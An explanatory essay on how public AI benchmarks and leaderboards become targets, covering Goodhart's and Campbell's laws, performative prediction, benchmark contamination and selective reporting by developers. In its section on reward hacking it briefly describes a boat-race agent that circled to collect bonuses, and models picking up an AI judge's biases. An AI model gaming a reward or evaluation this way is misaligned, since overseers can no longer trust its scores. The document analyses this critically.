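# How public metrics redirect the AI development they were meant to measure

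## How a published score becomes a target

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, usually by benchmark scores and sometimes by users' votes. Researchers introduced both to measure the field's progress. But customers and investors also read the rankings, and some use them to choose models, which gives developers a reason to work on whatever raises the score. The score then influences the progress it was meant to measure. Economists and social scientists described the same problem in monetary policy, policing and schools in the 1970s. It is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

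### What a benchmark consists of

Most current AI models get their abilities through machine learning, in which a program adjusts the model until it does well on many examples, called the training data. Test data are separate examples used to check the finished model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and test data, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model must name the digit in each image, and its score is the share of test images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

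The images are split because a model could memorise the answer to every training image and still fail on a new one, so only unseen images can test its ability. The score is the model's average result on the test items, but people read it as an estimate of its average result on all items of that kind it might be given. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading it that way. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent random draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

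The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much early AI research, but researchers repeatedly promised it translation or object recognition within months or years and failed to deliver. In response, the agency began testing systems this way in the late 1980s. It published data for well-defined problems and judged the results on data the researchers had not seen. Funding therefore depended on the scores almost from the beginning. The scores were proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for something people care about but cannot measure directly. A funder wants a machine that translates, but it can count only correct answers on one collection of sentences.

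Competition most threatens the independence of the test data from the model. One threat is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train language models on text from the web, where evaluators often publish their questions. Test-set overfitting can occur without such a leak. A team tests its model, changes something, tests again and keeps the changes that raised the score. Some of those changes helped only because they happened to suit those particular questions, and they do not raise the score on new questions of the same kind. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how, in machine learning competitions, a team's score on the public leaderboard keeps improving while its model's true performance does not. The danger may be smaller in practice than in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of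 Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for something they could control more directly. Many chose a monetary aggregate, a total of the money in an economy under some definition, and each country picked the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain changed its method of monetary management in 1971. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

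By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart writes that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but that it seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observations. A common explanation, quoted in McIntyre (2000), is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, so business moves to another kind of money when one is limited.

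In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the American social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that the more officials use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some of it came from police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. Officers could falsify the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to earlier break-ins, many of which the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed they had not committed. The pressure therefore changed the sentences that courts handed down as well as the statistics.

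Campbell's clearest case is close to AI benchmarking. Schools in Texarkana paid contractors to teach disadvantaged children, basing the pay on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. People generally considered this a scandal, but the contractors pointed out that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Campbell noted that people were still debating whether contractors could drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

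Teaching the actual items corresponds to contamination in AI. Drilling on similar items corresponds to training on the test task, which means training on material that resembles the test's tasks and format without using its questions. Such drilling is no easier to judge in AI than it was in Texarkana. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that a model that scores well after it may be like a worse student who came better prepared to the exam.

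The sentence people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects to get one.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern made three different claims. Goodhart was concerned with prediction. A correlation that policymakers relied on broke down once they used it to guide policy, without anyone having to cheat. Campbell was concerned with how people behave, and Manheim (2020) makes much the same distinction between the two in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Campbell's claim also covered both the number and the activity it measures. Strathern's version is the most general and the least qualified. Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell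 wrote "the more", but in her wording the measure stops being good.

Campbell's double claim is the most useful of these for AI, because one half can be true without the other. A leaderboard may still rank models correctly while research narrows to whatever the leaderboard covers.

### The loop, step by step

Three parties take part. The evaluator builds the benchmark and publishes the scores. The developer builds the models. The user is anyone who acts on a score, whether a customer, an investor or another researcher. Their actions form a feedback loop:

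1. The evaluator publishes a ranking.
2. Users act on it, for instance by buying the top model or investing in its developer. They need not trust it much. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) kept using leaderboards that they distrusted, as rough filters.
3. A higher score is now worth something to the developer. Technology executives, Hardt observes, now tell shareholders how their companies' models did on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level.
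4. The developer moves staff, training data and computing power toward the score. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.
5. The evaluator tests the new models and publishes again. Part of the change in the ranking is now a consequence of the earlier ranking.

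Measurement of this kind, whose publication changes the thing it measures, is performative.

The fourth step can go well or badly, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. Suppose a benchmark of school mathematics becomes important and scores rise by ten points. Developers may have built models that reason better, in which case the models will improve on other problems too. Developers may instead have moved people onto school mathematics from work that nobody was ranking, such as translation. The gain in mathematics is then real, but the other work has suffered. A third possibility is that the models memorised the questions.

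Memorised questions are only one reason a score can rise without an improvement in ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds selective reporting of results and tuning a model to the preferences of the people who rate it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such as a fresh set of problems or a test of related skills.

The evaluator may do little to stop manipulation of the score. Goodhart points out in his encyclopedia entry that an authority that has set a target often wants to show success, and may not act when it notices manipulation.

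### Four ways for the score and the goal to come apart

Goodhart noticed a pattern but did not specify its causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce it. In the paper's notation, G is the goal and M is the metric. A decision-maker cannot observe G, and so accepts only options whose M reaches a threshold c. On a leaderboard, the options are models, M is the score and G is how useful a model is. A user who looks only at the top five models has in effect chosen a value of c.

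Regressional Goodhart comes from noise and is unavoidable with an imperfect metric. If the metric M equals the goal G plus a random error, the options with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a lucky error. Suppose ability and luck each follow a bell curve and vary equally from model to model. A model that scores ten points above average then has an expected ability only five points above average. On a leaderboard of a hundred closely matched models, the one in first place probably owes its position partly to questions that happened to suit it.

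Noise may explain part of what Goodhart saw in 1975, because central banks had picked the monetary aggregates with the best past record, and a best record is partly luck. But without that luck, those aggregates would only have fallen back to the level of the rest, and he thought they had done worse.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, is a plausible example in AI. A model that classifies 95% of the digits correctly is clearly better than one that classifies 80% correctly. At 99.87%, a model makes only 13 errors in 10,000 images, so a difference between two models at that level may come down to how each labels a few illegible digits.

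Causal Goodhart comes from the decision-maker's own intervention. For example, if pupils' results on two school tests correlate and a teacher trains the pupils in general test-taking skills, results on both tests may rise, but a pupil's result on one will probably predict the other less well. A developer that uses a benchmark to guide its work can make the same mistake in good faith. It notices that its better models follow the required answer format, so it trains the next model heavily on the format. The score rises because the scoring program can read more of the answers, though the model has no more knowledge.

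Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The user wants a useful model, while the developer wants the sale and knows which score the user will look at. The plainest example is a developer that trains on the published test questions to win the sale, and Manheim and Garrabrant tie Campbell's law most closely to cases like this. They also count the cobra effect as adversarial Goodhart. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The reward itself created the motive to cheat, as a cash prize for the top score might.

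How far such manipulation goes depends on what it costs. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses people who pay to alter the information a prediction model uses about them. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squares of the model's weights. Doubling the weight on one input therefore quadruples that input's contribution to the bias.

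Regressional and extremal effects arise even if no developer knows about the ranking, because the user's selection is enough to cause them. On a leaderboard, causal and adversarial effects arise only when a developer responds to the score. An influential public score therefore adds new problems to the errors a private score would also have.

### Reward hacking

Writers on AI also apply Goodhart's law to reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to collect more of a numerical reward that is a proxy for what the designers want. TDWI (2026), a training organisation for data professionals, describes an agent in a simulated boat race that learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses instead of completing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen even if nobody publishes the score. In the feedback loop, people in companies respond to a public number because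 other people are watching it, and they would do so even if their training rewards were perfect.

Some developers train a model on the verdicts of an AI judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the trained model may pick up the judge's biases, such as favouring long answers, without getting any better. If a public benchmark relies on the same judge, those biases can raise the model's score, so a developer who wants a higher rank has a reason not to correct them.

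## The difference between performative and predictive measurement

A measurement is performative if publishing it changes the thing it measures, and predictive if it provides information about that thing without changing it. The test is whether the thing would have developed differently if nobody had published the number. A weather forecast is predictive because publishing it leads people to take umbrellas but doesn't affect the rain. A school ranking is usually performative. Parents apply to the schools at the top, those schools can then pick from more applicants, and the next exam results partly reflect who got in.

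Whether a measurement is predictive or performative depends on the object in question. A rain forecast is predictive for rain but performative for umbrella sales, because people buy umbrellas when they expect rain. Likewise, publishing a benchmark score does not change the tested model, so the score can still describe that model accurately, but it may change the developer's next one.

It is often hard to tell whether publishing a metric changed what followed, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed secret. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987, DARPA's first speech-to-text benchmark showed that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The article says this result helped bring on an "AI winter", a period of reduced interest and funding. If so, the benchmark was performative,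 and funding would have held up better without the published scores. That is plausible but hard to check, because the market for specialised AI computers collapsed at about the same time.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent but becomes the subject of a rumour that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank fails. Merton calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasts it with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.

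Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other ways to find a job, so many did take work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists could then cite this as proof of their claim. Merton also had evidence that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

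A footnote in the essay describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Traffic forecasts can work this way. If an app shows a road as clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

Some economists thought that such effects made accurate forecasting impossible. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict, and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would still come true.

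Here ŷ is the prediction and y is the outcome, both between 0 and 1. The response function R gives the outcome that follows each published prediction, so y = R(ŷ). A public prediction comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Suppose a candidate's supporters tend to stay home when victory looks safe, and the candidate's share of the vote is 0.66 − 0.2ŷ. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the candidate will get 54%, but a pollster who allows for the effect can publish 55% and be exactly right.

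Such a prediction always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The graph of R is then an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the prediction. If R jumps, there may be no such prediction. For example, if any forecast of 50% or more leads to a result of 40%, and any lower forecast leads to 60%, every published forecast will be wrong.

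So a number can change the thing it measures and still be accurate, but its accuracy does not show that the change was good. In Merton's bank example, a prediction that the bank will survive and a prediction that it will fail would each come true if made. A forecaster who cared only about being right would have no reason to prefer predicting survival.

### MacKenzie's types of performativity

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it in the 1950s for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself the apology. The sociologist Michel Callon later extended the idea to economics, which he thought shaped the economy as well as describing it.

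The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, sorts such cases by the strength of the effect. In generic performativity, people in a market use a theory, model or dataset from economics, whether or not it makes any difference. In effective performativity, their use of it affects the market. In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, their use of it makes the market more like the model. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, treats Barnesian performativity as another name for Merton's idea.

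The standard example is the pricing of options, which are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a mathematical theory of what an option should cost. MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. Traders could buy options that looked cheap by the formula and sell those that looked expensive, which pushed prices towards the formula. The economist Nicolas Brisset disputes this account in a 2017 reply, arguing that the model never became self-fulfilling.

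MacKenzie also describes counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like it. Markets seldom behave exactly as a model assumes, but MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, reserve the term for cases where using the model itself undermines its assumptions. Portfolio insurance, a technique that drew on option theory, is a well-known candidate. Investors who used it sold stock futures as prices fell to limit their losses. The theory assumed that they could trade without moving the price, but when many of them sold at once in the crash of October 1987, their selling helped push the price down. How much it contributed is still disputed.

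MacKenzie's types of performativity in finance also fit leaderboards. If developers cite a leaderboard but build the same models they would have built anyway, its performativity is only generic. Its performativity is effective if it changes what they build. It is Barnesian if that change makes the ranking more accurate, for instance because the top developer attracts more investment and uses it to build a better model. Goodhart's law describes the counterperformative case, in which pressure on a measure makes it a worse measure.

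The philosopher Maki, in *Saving Austin From MacKenzie*, objects that this use of Austin's word "performative" blurs two relations. Saying "I apologise" is itself the apology, whereas traders who use a formula only cause prices to move. The objection is fair as a point about language. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,741 publications that use the word and described the field as fragmented. For measurement, only the causal sense matters, because the counterfactual question is what publishing a metric caused.

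### Law school rankings in the United States

The best-known study of a performative ranking is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. It examines how the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings affect law schools, and relies mainly on long interviews with deans, other administrators and professors. Interviews suit the counterfactual question of what a school would have done without the rankings fairly well, because a dean can explain why a policy changed. They are much less suited to estimating the size of the effect, and people may blame a ranking for decisions they would have made anyway.

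Espeland and Sauder use the term reactivity for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. One of the two mechanisms they identify is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a law school's rank depends on surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges rate schools' reputations. Few of them know most of the schools well, so they may fall back on what they remember of earlier rankings. Applicants also use the rankings to choose between schools. A small difference in rank, which may have been only noise, can therefore become a real difference in students and reputation.

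The other mechanism is commensuration, which converts different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. A school that trains local lawyers in evening classes and a school that trains future law professors have different purposes. A ranking puts both on one scale, and whatever the formula leaves out drops out of the comparison. Readers then find it natural to ask which school is better, and administrators have to explain why theirs fell three places.

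The effects went well beyond admissions. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and spent more on brochures for the academics who filled in the reputation surveys. Staff jobs also changed. Careers advisers, for example, spent time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had work, because the formula included the employment rate. Some schools gamed the formula by giving their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, or by moving students with low test scores into part-time programmes that it did not cover.

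These responses affect legal education differently. Giving a graduate a temporary job just before the count raises the school's number but does little else. Moving scholarship money is a real change, but it mostly redistributes students who would have gone to law school anyway, so one school's average test score rises as another's falls. Improving teaching to attract applicants would be a real gain for students.

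### The mathematics of performative prediction

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model has no effect on the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. One of its examples is a bank that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

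A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Each data point Z consists of some features, such as a borrower's income, and an outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is on that data point. Ordinary theory draws Z from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replaced D with D(θ), the distribution that results once somebody uses the model with parameters θ. They call the average loss on that distribution the performative risk:

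PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters now appear twice. Changing θ changes the predictions, and it also changes the data on which they will succeed or fail. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Its owner could retrain it on those data and get the same model back.
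- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts that probability as ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. Here μ is the coin's bias before any prediction, and ε is the strength of the feedback. A stable model has to match the bias it creates, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two are equal only when ε is zero.

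With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is about 0.33. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up only about 77% of the time. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecasts push the coin further from fifty-fifty, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

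A model can reach a low loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the data as they currently are, while steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model's loss is about 0.007 higher than the stable model's, but steering then lowers it by about 0.011. Anyone who saw only the final loss would conclude that the optimal model was the better forecaster.

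In practice, companies deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to it and repeat. In the coin example, each round replaces θ with μ + εθ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25. It never reaches the optimal value of 0.33, because data collected under one model does not show what would happen under another.

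Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where the three quantities have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If θ moves by some distance, D(θ) moves by at most ε times that distance. They measure the movement of D(θ) by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least work it takes to reshape one heap of data into another.
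- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its best point. A high γ pins the best model down firmly.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never converge, because each new model can disturb the data as much as retraining corrects for. In an extreme case, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

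Weak feedback also keeps stable points close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. If the data barely change in response to the model, a company that keeps retraining will end up near the best available model.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the restriction on how the data react. It shows that any learning algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average loss per round ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In the case where retraining flips between 0 and 1, for example, a learner could predict the average of all outcomes so far. Its prediction would settle near ½, outcomes of 0 and 1 would occur about equally often, and no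 fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on those outcomes. Stability in this sense is a property of the predictions over the long run, since no single prediction is stable.

### Replacing the model with a published metric

Perdomo and colleagues analysed deployed predictive models. Replacing the model with a published benchmark adapts their framework, and their theorems do not carry over automatically. In this adaptation, θ is the evaluator's choices, such as which tasks to include and how to weight them. D(θ) is the range of AI models that developers build once the evaluator publishes scores under those choices. The loss is the gap between a model's score and its real usefulness, and retraining corresponds to revising the benchmark.

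A benchmark is stable if its evaluator has no reason to revise it after examining the models developers built in response. An optimal benchmark has the smallest gap between score and usefulness once developers have responded. To find an optimal benchmark, the evaluator would have to anticipate how developers will respond, like the player who moves first in a game.

The most important difference is that the evaluator does not observe the outcome. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted and can retrain its model on that result, but an evaluator gets no comparable information about how useful an AI model was. The evaluator therefore needs evidence from outside the benchmark even to tell that the benchmark needs revising.

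A small gap between score and usefulness doesn't guarantee useful models. Suppose a benchmark leaves out translation, so every developer stops working on translation. The models end up equally bad at it, so they differ only in the skills the benchmark covers. The benchmark then ranks them by overall usefulness more accurately than before, although they have all become less useful. This is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense. An evaluator who wants good models has to judge the models themselves as well as the accuracy of the ranking.

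Time also matters more for benchmarks than in the basic framework, where deploying the same predictive model twice produces the same data. An unchanged benchmark will not produce the same AI models in its third year as in its first, because developers have had time to study its format and some of its questions may have leaked onto the web. The theorems of 1954 and 2020 also both rely on small changes having small effects, and rankings can violate this assumption. If customers flock to whichever model is first, a difference of a tenth of a point can move a lot of money.

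Finally, developers can respond in more ways than the people in the 2020 paper's main simulation. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who altered features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better credit score. They assumed that these changes did not affect whether an applicant would default, so only the scores improved. An AI developer can likewise raise its model's score without improving the model, but it can also make the model better at the task.

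### Redirected effort and added effort

A developer's choice of what to work on resembles a problem that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. In their model, an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, and strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest.

A developer divides ten units of effort between two skills, spending m units on one that is measured and u units on one that isn't. The model's true value is √m + √u, and its benchmark score is √m. Both skills count equally toward the value, and the square roots make each extra unit of effort on a skill add less than the one before, so an even split gives the highest value. The score is then √5, or 2.24, and the value is 4.47.

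Now the evaluator publishes the scores and customers start choosing by them. The developer still gives the unmeasured skill half weight, perhaps because customers notice it after a few weeks, and so maximises √m + ½√u. An extra unit of effort adds 1/(2√m) through the measured skill and 1/(4√u) through the unmeasured one. These are equal when m is four times u, so the developer puts eight units into m and two into u. The score rises to 2.83, but the value falls to 4.24.

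Publication may also bring in new effort. If higher scores attract enough investment to fund twelve units, the developer will divide them in the same proportion. The score then rises to 3.10 and the value rises to 4.65, above its level before publication.

| Situation | Effort on m | Effort on u | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units, split evenly | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Ten units, u at half weight | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
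| Twelve units, u at half weight | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Twelve units, split evenly | 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 4.90 |

Publication had two effects here, which should be judged separately. Redirecting effort reduced value by 0.23, while adding effort increased it by about 0.4. The total shows that the benchmark helped, but someone who looked only at the total might miss that twelve units of effort, divided evenly, would have produced 4.90. Looking only at the neglected skill would suggest that the benchmark did harm.

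Whether an increase in total effort outweighs the redirection depends on how unevenly the developer divides its effort. If u has half weight, total effort has to rise by only about 11% to make up for the redirection. If the developer ignored u completely, its effort would have to double to twenty units for the model to be as valuable as it was at the start.

Redirection can also improve the outcome. The example assumes that the developer divided its effort ideally before anyone published a score. If it had started with two units on m and eight on u, a benchmark that moved it to an even split would have raised the value from 4.24 to 4.47 with the same total effort.

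In the same example, a ranking can stay accurate while it changes what developers do. Suppose one developer has ten units and another has twelve, and both count u at half weight. Their scores are 2.83 and 3.10 and their values are 4.24 and 4.65, so the leaderboard puts them in the right order. If both had ten units but one kept to an even split, the order would be wrong, because that developer would have the better model and the lower score. Comparing scores across years can also mislead, since the first developer's score rose from 2.24 to 2.83 while its model got worse.

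In all of these cases the score accurately measures the skill it covers. A developer with ten units could also reach 3.10 by memorising some of the test questions, and its model would still be worth only 4.24.

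## How benchmark scores reach buyers, researchers and investors

Developers have little reason to try to raise a benchmark score that nobody acts on. Models with higher scores get more use, and some buyers and researchers consult public rankings when deciding which models to try. It is harder to show that a published score caused the choice, because a good model would attract users even if nobody had ranked it.

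### What developers put in their announcements

AI companies now publish their main benchmark results more in press releases and blog posts than in peer-reviewed papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements for 139 models that 11 prominent developers released in 2025. It excluded research papers and model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually discuss safety. The researchers manually recorded every benchmark mentioned and merged different versions of the same one, which left 231 benchmarks. One researcher sorted these by what their creators claimed they measured, and the other two reviewed the result.

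Most of the 231 benchmarks (146, or 63%) were used by only one developer, and 89 were used for only one model. About 17 were used by at least six of the 11 developers. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, which appeared in 47% of the announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

Companies report so few of the same benchmarks that readers can seldom compare their models from the announcements. Developers can also choose to report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten by chance. Each developer can then publish an accurate table in which its own model wins all ten benchmarks shown.

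Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a coding benchmark, but only 54% of the announcements that used it called it one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety, so a customer who read only the announcements could not have chosen a model based on its safety.

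Developers also kept citing a benchmark with known errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are now "marketing tools as much as they serve a scientific process". The pattern fits that conclusion, but they inferred developers' motives from it without interviewing anyone. Some of the variety is innocent, because a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't, and found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting or optimising for the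 reported ones. However, it deliberately excluded systems heavily tuned for one benchmark, which are the most likely to show such an effect.

A developer's influence can begin before a benchmark exists. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had agreed to keep the partnership secret until then. OpenAI promised not to train on the questions, but only verbally.

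### How scores reach researchers

Announcements also influence which benchmarks researchers examine. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which searched for faults in benchmarks, took part of its sample from the main results tables of five recent model releases. It kept the benchmarks that at least two of the five developers had reported, on the grounds that these carry the most weight as evidence of ability. This is a sensible way to find influential benchmarks, but it gives benchmarks more scrutiny once companies advertise with them. The audit partly made up for this with a second sample from a major machine learning conference.

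*The Trust Paradox* asked how researchers choose the models they work with. Its evidence comes from interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with eight computer scientists, whom the lead author recruited through the University of Waterloo and through other participants. Six were graduate students and two were postdoctoral researchers. The lead author also analysed all the interviews himself. The main counts were:

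| What interviewees reported | Number out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Preferred rankings based on users' votes to fixed benchmarks | 8 |
| Chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations | 7 |
| Thought that developers could manipulate benchmarks | 7 |
| Distrusted rankings but still found them useful | 6 |
| Had known little or nothing about leaderboards | 5 |
| Used a leaderboard to narrow down their options | 3 |
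| Felt pressure to compare their work with the top models | 3 |

Five of the eight participants had barely heard of leaderboards and only three described using one as a filter, which does not fully support the paper's summary that all eight used leaderboards they distrusted. Their unanimous preference for voting was partly a first impression, formed when the interviewer showed them examples of both kinds of leaderboard.

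All three interviewees in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, said peer reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models. Researchers in human–computer interaction, privacy and computer systems reported no such pressure. One interviewee said reviewers sometimes asked why a study had not used a larger model, which a university budget could not cover. Researchers may therefore have to follow a ranking they distrust. One language researcher, however, looked for topics on which the top models did badly, because there was more left to discover there.

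Leaderboard results may reach people indirectly, through recommendations from colleagues who have read the rankings. The interviews did not establish where the recommendations came from, and a sample of eight people from one university's network cannot show how common any of this is.

### Do higher-scoring models get more use?

Detailed data on adoption come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly all the major companies. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed 358 model versions there between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each version's capability from its results on many benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation, and compared it with the version's share of all text processed by models on the marketplace.

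Among models from the same developer, and after allowing for price, speed and other features, a model one standard deviation more capable had about fifteen times the share of use. On the same estimate, a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about a third more use. The relationship varied by task: a lead of one standard deviation went with about twenty times the share in programming but less than twice the share in trivia, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

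The typical top model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other companies. This gives developers a strong reason to keep improving whatever customers respond to.

But the data do not show that customers respond to the scores themselves. A programmer who tries two models on her own code will probably keep the better one, which will probably also have the higher benchmark scores. Caoui (2025) found that when people compare two models' answers, the quality they perceive is strongly associated with the models' benchmark performance. Scores and usage could therefore rise together even if no customer looked at a leaderboard. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find a score that changed while the model stayed the same, for instance because the evaluator corrected a mistake, and check whether usage changed too.

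Some technical papers treat the commercial effect as established. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that leaderboard rank "correlates with commercial adoption" and cites one earlier work in support. The OpenRouter data support a correlation between use and benchmark performance, but they do not show how much of it is due to published ranks.

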